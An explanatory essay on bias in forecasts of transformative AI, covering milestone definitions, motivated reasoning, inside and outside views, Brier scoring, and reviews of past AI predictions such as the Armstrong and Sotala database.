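# Motivated reasoning and reference classes in forecasts of transformative AI

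## What is forecast, and two ways of forecasting it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers, company heads and forecasting groups publish estimates of when it will arrive, and governments, charities and individuals plan around them. Most of these forecasters care about the answer. A founder raising money may do better if the date is near, while a critic who has spent ten years dismissing the idea as hype may do better if it is far off.

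Anyone who has to estimate a date for transformative AI, or rely on someone else's estimate, faces three questions. Is the estimate distorted, either by what the forecaster wants or by a more innocent error? If so, does looking at how similar cases turned out help correct it? And since neither inquiry is likely to produce a firm date, what should a person do while the date is uncertain? Answering these questions requires a few concepts, starting with a definition of what is being forecast.

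### The date depends on the milestone

The question "When will we get artificial general intelligence (AGI)?" can't be answered until AGI is defined. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, defines it as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A system that matched the best mathematicians but cost a hundred times their salary would not qualify.

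The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, often uses a narrower target called the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That could happen inside one company while work in most other offices changed little. Forecasters care about it mainly because AI that writes AI software may speed up later AI development.

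A third kind of threshold concerns the state of the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at AI capable enough to bring civilisational change. Any of these would qualify: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals that people did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Even these three could be met in different years. A new model could meet the first on the day its training ends, but mass unemployment would come only after many employers had changed how they work.

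How much difference does the choice make? The best comparison holds the forecaster and the evidence fixed and changes only the milestone. At the start of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put even odds on an Automated Coder by late 2029. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI and treats as AGI, Kokotajlo's even-odds date was December 2030, about a year later. For Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland the two dates were early 2032 and January 2035, a gap of about three years. (Both have since moved a long way forward: in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.)

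Sharper definitions only help up to a point. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can all see it and sensibly pack for it, but once they are in the thickening mist they may disagree about when they entered. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI should already count as AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but concedes that this is debatable.

A forecast date can also depend on a condition that few readers notice. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures forecasters admitted that they had never been clear about whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their own supplementary material implied that they were predicting what would actually happen, but some of them had been assuming no slowdown. Their dates now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically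 feasible, so if governments halted development and the milestone never came, that would not count against the forecasts.

### A timeline is a spread of years

In forecasting, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated milestone arrives. Most published timelines rise fairly steeply to a peak in the near future and then have a long right tail, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive decades after the peak. Because of that tail, the distribution's mode, median and mean differ.

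Ord works through Kokotajlo's distribution for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as it stood in early 2026. The mode, or single most likely year, was 2028. The median, the year by which the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving, was 2030. The 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The headlines "Expert's most likely year for AGI is 2028" and "Expert thinks AGI probably won't arrive by 2028" would both be correct, because 2028 was the most likely year but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

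Ord also divides the same distribution by American presidential term. The current term gets 28%, the next one 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would be ignoring almost two thirds of the probability.

People have already confused the mode of a published forecast with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in that year. The group later added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later, but by then many readers had taken the title as a prediction. When they released a new model, several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the reporters wrongly compared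 the old mode with newer figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the mismatched comparison made the delay look longer. The post also warns that running a model once with every input at its median can give a date significantly different from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

Ord suspects that a substantial part of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. That seems right, and it also makes it easy for forecasters' wishes to influence what they report. A forecaster who wants an early date can quote the mode, and one who wants a late date can emphasize the tail, without either saying anything false.

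### Wanting a particular answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular answer. She argued that both work by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference people use. People who want to be accurate use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones they consider most likely to yield the conclusion they want. The motivated reasoning that matters for AI forecasts is the directional kind.

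The process starts with a selective search of memory. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. They can also build theories about why their personality suits them to study. Similarly, a forecaster who hopes for an early date might think first of benchmarks that were beaten years ahead of schedule, while one who hopes for a late date might think of delays to self-driving cars, and both could be remembering accurately.

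Kunda held that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They often accept an unwelcome conclusion when the arguments for it are strong enough. This has constrained forecasts of AGI's arrival less than it constrains beliefs about many other questions, because when a careful forecaster's own 80% interval covers more than two decades, a person can defend almost any date inside it.

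Motivated reasoning is different from lying. A chief executive who privately expects AGI in 2040 but tells investors 2029 is lying, while one who reviews the evidence with investors at the back of their mind and comes to expect 2029 is not. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the second case, in which people do not realise that their goals have biased their reasoning, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had a different goal. A forecaster's sincerity is therefore poor evidence that the forecast is unbiased.

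Motivated reasoning also differs from errors that involve no wish, but this distinction is much harder to draw in practice. In the 1970s critics pointed out that researchers could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning without mentioning motives. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem more plausible given what they already believe. Some theorists concluded that the dispute could not be settled, at least in research on how people explain successes and failures. AI forecasting has the same difficulty. An engineer at a leading laboratory who expects AGI soon may own shares in the company, but may also have seen models that the public has not. We cannot tell from the forecast alone whether the financial interest or the private evidence led to it.

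Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias. Kunda reviewed experiments in which researchers gave people more reason to be accurate without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by warning them that they would have to justify their judgements to others. People who were warned relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and moved further from their starting number when they estimated probabilities. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, the warning worked only if people heard it before they saw the evidence. But several biases persisted despite the warning, and in one study people who expected to justify themselves became more likely to let irrelevant details make their predictions less extreme.

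### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the best-known forecasting error that does not require wishful thinking. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky 1977), a report for the American defence research agency, distinguishes two kinds of information. When a publisher predicts the sales of a new novel, what it knows about the book's author, style and plot is singular information, while what it knows about how novels sell in general is distributional information, or base-rate data. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information.

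When people plan their own work, this produces what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy: they expect to finish sooner and more cheaply than similar projects did. Scientists and writers do this despite long experience of missing their own deadlines. Wishful thinking is sometimes the cause, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that the fallacy frequently occurs even when underestimating carries a penalty. They attributed it mostly to the way small risks combine. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike, the weather holds, and so on. Suppose there are ten independent hazards, each with a 7% chance of occurring. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, so a planner who considers each hazard separately and finds it unlikely will still be late about half the time.

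Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take, instead of what might go wrong. Kahneman later named the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. An inside view bases the forecast on the particulars of the case, such as its plan, causes and trends. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, argues that the inside view makes forecasts overly optimistic because it anchors them on plans and scenarios. An outside view starts with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and bases the forecast on how those cases turned out.

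*Beware the 'inside view'* describes how Kahneman learned the difference while working with a team in 1970s Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of work, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known this when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's, but he had not connected the two. The team discussed his answer for a few minutes and carried on as before, and the book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke, and bases his case for the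 outside view on the general argument that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

For AI, the AI Futures Project's forecasts are mostly inside views. They extrapolate measured trends, such as how much AI speeds up the programmers who use it. Davidson's forecast is an outside view, based on what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort and computing power went into the field each year and that AGI had not yet arrived. Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with other plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%. The gap between that 8% and the 35–65% before 2028 from Lifland and colleagues does not come from method alone. More than five years of evidence separate the two estimates, and Davidson offered the 8% as a starting point for people to update on the kind of evidence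 that the inside view uses.

There are two reasons to doubt that the outside view suits this problem. First, Kahneman and Tversky, who proposed it, accepted that some prediction problems are essentially unique, with little or no base-rate data. One of their two examples was predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia, which is similar to predicting when someone will build AGI. They thought that rewording the question could sometimes help, because the costs of two unrelated inventions may be impossible to compare, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets can be compared. Second, the planning fallacy is about people's own projects, and most people who forecast AI are predicting somebody else's, so it does not follow that their dates are too early.

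### Scoring a probability

Testing whether any of these methods works requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, but probabilities are hard to score. If a forecaster gives an event a 27% chance and it happens, it is unclear whether the forecaster was wrong.

One test of forecasters is calibration: they are well calibrated if about 30% of the events to which they give a 30% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability they use. Checking this takes many forecasts. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. If 30% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers "30%" to every item is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen.

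The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.) For example, Kokotajlo's 27% for arrival by the end of 2028 scores (0.27 − 1)² = 0.53 if the milestone arrives in time and 0.27² = 0.07 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

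Because the error is squared, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 27% but announces 60% because a larger number wins more attention. Given that belief, the expected score is 0.27 × 0.16 + 0.73 × 0.36, or about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.20 or so expected from announcing 27%. This discourages exaggeration but not motivated reasoning, since a person who has sincerely talked themselves into 60% expects a good score for saying so, and only the outcomes can correct them.

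Forecasts of transformative AI are hard to check against outcomes because it will arrive once or not at all. A timeline gives a probability for every year, but one event settles all of them, so nobody can build a track record on the question while forecasts of it are still useful. Forecasters can build one on nearer-term questions, such as next year's benchmark results, but trusting their timelines on that basis assumes that skill at those questions carries over to transformative AI.

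## Motives and other biases that move an estimate

Forecasters cannot use outcomes to correct a timeline until it is too late for the timeline to be useful, so a bias in the estimate can last for years. Some biases come from wanting a particular date, but others would affect even a forecaster who did not care about the date.

### How a wish reaches a number

A forecaster who has left a secure job to work on AI risk might feel foolish if AGI turned out to be fifty years away. Even if she tries to make an honest estimate, her wish for AGI to come sooner first affects what she remembers. Through the selective memory search that Kunda described, she thinks first of results where AI did better than anyone expected.

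Next, our forecaster weighs the evidence. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) describes two standards that people apply. They ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like, and they usually can, because almost any claim has some support. They ask "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike, and the answer is usually no, because almost any study has some flaw. If one study reports that AI doubles programmers' speed and another reports no gain, our forecaster accepts the first and examines the methods of the second, where she finds a small sample and outdated tools. Both criticisms may be fair, but she never checked whether they also apply to the study she liked.

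The forecaster then has to choose which milestone to forecast. Easier milestones arrive sooner, so a forecaster who wants an early date can pick an easier one and give a respectable reason, for instance that AI will already be dangerous by then.

The choice of parameters can matter even more. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs about 1,000 times today's effective compute (the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), or about ten doublings. AGI is then five years away if effective compute doubles every six months and ten if it doubles every year. If AGI instead needs a million times today's effective compute, or about twenty doublings, the same growth rates give ten and twenty years. When the evidence doesn't settle either input, she can pick any of these dates by making two choices that each look reasonable.

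Finally, the forecaster has to decide when to stop building models. Kunda recalls Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people decide how good an option they need and stop searching once they find one that meets the standard. A forecaster who wants a date before 2032 might stop at the first model that gives one. Suppose 30% of the reasonable models she could build do. If she builds up to five, independently of one another, and stops at the first that gives such a date, her chance of getting one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. She would probably describe the earlier models as drafts with mistakes, and they may well have had some. The model she kept probably has mistakes too, but she stopped looking for them once it gave the date she wanted.

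A forecaster who wants a late date can follow the same steps and arrive at a date in the 2060s. A reader who checks each claim in either forecast may find no errors.

### Experiments on unequal scrutiny

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran the classic experiments on when people stop looking for evidence in 1992. They told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency and had them put a drop of saliva on a test strip. They told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants hoping for green stared at it much longer before accepting the result. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reproduces the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiments.

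In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of damning information one at a time until they reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going.

Dawson and colleagues measured the effect of unequal scrutiny with a well-known logic puzzle. In the original version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only those could break the rule. Most people miss the 7, and only around 20% solve the puzzle.

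The experimenters replaced the letters and numbers with a rule that could threaten the person testing it. A questionnaire first classed 44 Cornell undergraduates as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. The students then had to choose two cards to test a rule about a group of monks and rabbis. Some tested the rule that everyone low in emotional lability had died early, and others tested the rule that everyone high in it had. When the rule was about their own type, 46% of students chose correctly, compared with 10% when it was about the other type. Dawson and colleagues note that in earlier research, paying people for correct answers had done little to help them.

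Wanting to reject a conclusion made these students reason better. The same may be true of someone who attacks an unwelcome AI forecast, so pointing out the critic's motive does not answer the criticism. The evidence that needs checking is the evidence the critic accepted without scrutiny.

These experiments do not quite prove that the wish caused the results, because prior beliefs could also explain them. Most people believe they are healthy, so a participant waiting for a test strip to confirm it could reasonably suspect that the strip was slow. Similarly, a student who feels well may doubt that people with the same temperament all die early, and that doubt is a reason to look for exceptions.

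*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) separates the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs by varying the order in which people receive information. If people update their beliefs rationally, the order should not affect what they finally believe. But if learning one fact gives them a motive, it should distort how they process whatever comes afterwards. In the first study, participants saw reasons for or against real American ballot propositions, and learned which party's politicians had endorsed each one either before or after seeing the reasons. Endorsements from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But they had no larger effect when they came first, so despite their large effect, there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons.

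In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Their opinions drifted towards their assigned side as they read, which seems to account for about half of the difference between the two gaps, though Little and Nunnari had not planned that analysis in advance.

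The result concerns ballot propositions, so applying it to AI takes some extrapolation. If it applies, the forecasters most at risk of bias are those who have to defend a date in public. Someone who has published a book arguing that AGI is near, or decades away, already knows which side they will have to argue when they read the next AI result.

### Rejecting unwelcome claims about AI

Meikle (2018) studied judgements of AI directly in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah. The participants in its six studies were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three of the studies tested whether people reject claims about AI that they do not want to be true.

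In one study, 802 participants estimated how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving each year. Meikle calculated what their answers implied for fifty years later and asked whether they agreed with the result. A person who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that these answers implied computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.29 when computers were overtaking humans and 4.54 when they were overtaking chimpanzees, a difference that accounted for only about 1% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, whose average agreement was 4.31 for humans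 and 4.89 for chimpanzees.

Another study, with 639 participants, attached consequences to predictions. One group read that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most of the tasks that humans can do today. A second group also read that this would free people to pursue their passions, and a third that it would create mass unemployment. Across four such statements, agreement averaged 4.16 with no consequence attached, 4.15 with a pleasant one and 3.66 with an unpleasant one. The unpleasant consequence lowered agreement by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the pleasant one did not raise it. In a third study, with 909 participants, agreement averaged 4.09 when AI taking part in essentially all jobs was said to lead to prosperity and 3.48 when it was said to lead to poverty.

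This is decent evidence that people resist unpleasant claims about AI, but it doesn't show how far the resistance moves a forecast, because participants rated their agreement with a statement and did not give a date. A person who rejects "AI will do most tasks by 2060, causing mass unemployment" may accept the date and doubt the unemployment. Participants may also just think computers are more likely to overtake chimpanzees than to overtake us. And professional forecasters, who spend months on the question, may behave differently from people paid thirty cents to spend a few minutes on it.

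### Who gains from which date

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews research on which wishes lead to motivated reasoning. A wish for money can be enough, and so can simple enjoyment. For example, a coffee drinker may resist a study finding that coffee is unhealthy. Some psychologists think that even these cases depend on identity, so that the coffee drinker resists because being a coffee drinker is part of who they are. Hutmacher and colleagues think that relevance to identity probably best predicts how strong the effect will be, though they say this needs more testing. If they are right, a researcher who owns no shares in AI companies but whose career and friendships are built around AI risk could be more biased than a shareholder.

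The table lists motives that could plausibly affect an AI timeline. Nobody has measured how strong most of them are.

| Motive | Pushes the date | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | Earlier | Founders and executives of AI companies; charities that ask donors to treat AI risk as urgent |
| Attention | Earlier | Journalists, authors, podcast guests and new forecasting groups |
| Importance of one's work | Earlier | Engineers at leading AI companies; researchers in AI safety and policy |
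| Hope of living to see it | Earlier | Older enthusiasts; people who expect AI to cure a disease they have |
| Fear of looking odd | Later | Academics and officials whose colleagues regard AGI as science fiction |
| Comfort | Later | Anyone who finds the prospect frightening, including some of the people who work on it |
| An existing career | Later | Professionals whose skills AI would replace; critics known for calling AI hype |
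| Dislike of regulation | Later | Companies, investors and politicians who oppose new rules on AI |

The same person often appears in several rows. The head of an AI company may want investors to think AGI is close and regulators to think it is far away. Knowingly telling them different dates would be strategic misrepresentation, not motivated reasoning. A safety researcher may want their work to matter, which favours an early date, but also want enough time to finish it, which favours a late one. The hope of living to see AGI is associated with the Maes-Garreau law, according to which people predict that it will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

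### Do the incentives favour short timelines?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued that the incentives mostly favour short timelines and that many people who expected AGI soon had been duped. Technology companies gain when investors and the public think AGI is near. Taylor also described social pressure within the field. When the psychologist Gary Marcus said publicly that deep learning could not yet reason, some AI researchers attacked him, even though many of them agreed about the limitation. People who worried about AI risk also sometimes kept their reasons for short timelines private because they thought sharing them might speed up AI, so outsiders could not check those reasons. As evidence that the distortion was having a large effect, Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected very advanced AI within ten years.

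The writer Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but replied that this was little help in estimating the right date, because few people in the discussion had got their timelines from businesses. Most advocates of short timelines whom Alexander knew worked for nonprofits. Alexander's larger objection was that Taylor had counted the pressures on only one side. Alexander compared this to arguing that Americans support the Democratic Party because of their families and the advertisements they have seen, without mentioning that Republicans have families and see advertisements too. If someone could write an equally persuasive essay about the biases towards long timelines, neither essay should change anyone's mind.

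An essay about the pressure to favour long timelines would not have been hard to write in 2019. Several of the most prominent AI researchers said publicly that AGI was far away. Many in the field remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after promises failed, and had reason to fear that more hype would cause another. Taylor accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, but thought that an honest essay on that side would be weaker. Taylor also compared the debate to a trial, where each side presents its case and one turns out to be stronger.

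Alexander's argument is stronger on the main point. A list of pressures towards early dates cannot show that the overall bias is towards early dates, and the table above suggests that the direction of the bias depends on who is forecasting. Taylor's argument still supports the narrower conclusion that a technology executive's public prediction is weak evidence, because the executive might well have made it whether or not AGI was near. AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than most sceptics expected, but this does not show that the incentives were harmless, because people can make correct predictions for bad reasons.

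### When an accusation of bias can be tested

If a critic could find a motive for whatever date a forecaster gave, finding one is no reason to distrust the date the forecaster chose. Suppose an engineer at an AI company expects AGI in 2029. A critic can say that the engineer wants the company's shares to rise. If the engineer had said 2050, the critic could have said that the engineer wants a long career, and if the engineer had said 2038, that the engineer wants to avoid an argument at work.

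To avoid this, the accuser has to say in advance whose forecasts are biased, in which direction and roughly by how much. For example, an accuser might claim that people who own shares in AI companies give median dates at least three years earlier than people with the same evidence and no shares. That claim could turn out to be false, but it is difficult to establish that the two groups have the same evidence. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that to recognise a biased judgement, we need to know what an unbiased one would look like.

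One way to test whether insiders' optimism comes from private information is to ask them about something where they have the same motive but no such information. Employees of an AI company may know what its next model can do, but they are unlikely to know more than anyone else about how quickly hospitals will adopt it. If they are also unusually optimistic about hospital adoption, private evidence about the model is a less convincing explanation for their optimism.

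Another way to detect motivated reasoning is to look at the direction of a forecaster's past errors on settled questions. A forecaster who is merely ignorant should be too early on some questions and too late on others, while one who wants AI to arrive soon should be too early more often than not. A pattern of early errors doesn't prove a motive, since an honest mistake can also skew forecasts in one direction. The case is stronger if the errors are larger among people with more at stake.

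Researchers could also adapt Little and Nunnari's order test. They could give forecasters a file of evidence about AI progress, assign each of them to defend an early or a late date, and vary whether they learn their side before or after reading the file. This would show how much arguing for a side distorts forecasts of AI, though not whether any particular forecaster's date was distorted. Alexander suggested a simpler survey, which would ask AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. If far more of them were uncomfortable saying "ten years" than "fifty years", that would be evidence that social pressure favours late dates. When a forecaster has published a full model, critics can also check whether its doubtful choices all move the estimate in the same direction. That would be a fairer way to examine accusations of bias against a funder like Open Philanthropy than guessing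 at its staff's motives.

Even a well-supported accusation of motivated reasoning only justifies giving a forecast less weight, not believing the opposite. If an executive's prediction of 2029 turns out to be worthless as evidence, our estimate should return to what it was before we heard the prediction, and we still need other evidence to choose a date.

### Errors that need no wish

The best-documented of these errors is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate growth at a constant percentage rate. Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, what $1 in a bank would be worth after 20 and 40 years. At 10% annual growth, 61% guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. At 50% growth, everyone guessed too low for 40 years, with a median guess of roughly $135 when the right answer was about $11 million.

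Expecting steady yearly gains when progress is exponential could make AI forecasts too late. Meikle gives the example of a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver. To someone who expects steady gains, it seems a long way from human level, but it is only one tripling away. In 1990, scientists set out to decode the human genome within 15 years, having decoded about one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace the work would have taken thousands of years, but they correctly expected computers to keep getting faster and finished in 13 years.

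Meikle's other results make the connection to AI dates less clear. In September 2017, 213 participants estimated when computers would first do various things, including four that computers had already done. The median answer was in the future for all four. It was 2020 for beating a professional poker player, which a computer had done earlier in 2017, and 2030 for identifying types of cancer, which a computer had done in 2016. Meikle counts this as support for the view that people underestimate AI, but it may show only that most people don't follow AI news.

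The public expected human-level AI earlier than experts did, which is a bigger problem for the theory and the opposite of what Meikle had predicted. Meikle put questions from two earlier expert surveys to 388 people. For AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, the public's median date for even odds was 2040 and the experts' was 2045. For a 90% chance, the dates were 2055 and 2075. The public also gave even odds that a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell it from a person by typed conversation, by 2030, compared with 2040 for the experts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts had answered several years earlier, before some of the advances that the public had since seen. Still, the results do not support adjusting every intuitive forecast towards an earlier date.

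A spreadsheet largely removes exponential growth bias because the formula does the compounding. But it doesn't show whether the growth will continue, and a forecaster who extends a trend past the point where money, chips or data run short will get a date that is too early.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. Someone who reads *AI 2027* before making their own estimate may start at 2027 and adjust too little. Someone who starts from an old survey that gave 2060 may settle on a date that is too late for the same reason. Kunda cites experiments in which time pressure made errors of this kind worse, so an estimate given on the spot in an interview deserves less trust than one the person has worked on. A simple precaution is to write down a date before looking at anyone else's.

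Herding happens when forecasters adjust their estimates towards each other's. Some of this is sensible, since other forecasters may know something useful, but it makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose five people privately favour 2028, 2030, 2034, 2040 and 2048, and each then moves halfway towards the median of 2034. They will publish 2031, 2032, 2034, 2037 and 2041. The range has shrunk from twenty years to ten, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. A reader who treats the five dates as independent will be too confident.

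Selection can distort the average forecast even if every forecaster reasons perfectly. People who think AGI is near have more reason to make forecasting it their job. Suppose that out of 1,000 well-informed people, 200 expect AGI within ten years and 800 do not, and that 10% of the first group and 1% of the second become AI forecasters. That makes 20 forecasters who expect AGI within ten years and 8 who don't. A survey of these forecasters would find that 71% expect AGI within ten years, although only 20% of well-informed people do.

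Selection bias may have affected the two expert surveys that Meikle used. All 21 experts in the Turing test survey were attending a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other survey drew partly on people at conferences about AGI and the theory of AI, and only 170 of the 550 people invited replied. People who think AGI is impossible, or centuries away, have little reason to attend such a conference or to answer questions about when it will arrive.

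## Testing the record of AI predictions for bias

One way to test AI forecasters for bias is to collect old predictions and look for the pattern that the bias would produce. If people predict what they hope to live to see, older people should expect a shorter wait. If experts know something useful, their dates should differ from those of journalists. If forecasters pick a date that is comfortably far off, the wait they predict should stay the same from one decade to the next.

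### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known test of this kind is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for AI that could match human cognitive performance.

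Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance, or the median answer of a survey. Armstrong left dates for only partial AI or only superintelligence unchanged, because the list had about as many of one as of the other. Some phrases required judgement, such as "within thirty years", which means a wait of 30 years if it gives an end date but 15 if it gives a range.

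The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. But 34 of the 95 predictions gave a date between 16 and 25 years after they were made. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecaster wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed and found a similar distribution, so they suspected that recent forecasters were repeating their predecessors' mistakes. They also reported that experts were about as likely as non-experts to choose a date in the 16–25 year range, with 34% of 62 expert predictions falling there, compared with 39% of 33 non-expert ones.

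The cluster is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Only predictions for dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failed predictions were bound to include few long waits. In a blog post from the same year, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong added that nobody in the database before the 1990s had predicted a wait of more than fifty years. Pessimists of that period tended to say that AI was impossible, so they gave no date to plot.

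Forecasters can also predict the same wait in every decade without being biased. Someone who thought human-level AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year would give even odds of it arriving within 20 years, and would have said the same in 1970, 1990 and 2010. That may be a poor model of how technology develops, but it doesn't require wishful thinking. The latest predictions in the cluster may also turn out to be about right. A person who said "16 to 25 years" in 2010 was predicting 2026–2035, which is where many well-informed forecasters now put most of their probability.

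### A misread spreadsheet column

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explains that the 62 "experts" were the predictions marked "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a person had arrived at a date. The label covered AI researchers who offered a hunch and, apparently, journalists who relied on what researchers thought, but not AI researchers who built a model. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

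Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both the expert and non-expert groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert and the magazine writer Brad Darrach as an expert. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the label overlapped with real expertise. But Grace thought the result was too muddled to show much about experts.

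The problem Grace found invalidates the claim that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. It doesn't affect the wide spread of dates or the cluster at 16 to 25 years, since neither depends on who was an expert. People had been able to download the data for years before Grace found the problem.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

The idea that the hope of living to see AGI, one of the motives in the previous section's table, affects predictions goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Maes noticed that some colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, Maes compared the dates people had publicly predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data, but according to Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the years matched for everyone.

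Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned the observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. The Maes-Garreau point, partly named after the journalist Joel Garreau, is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within" that point. Kelly also charted predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would make the future impossible to imagine. Half of the people who made these predictions expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100.

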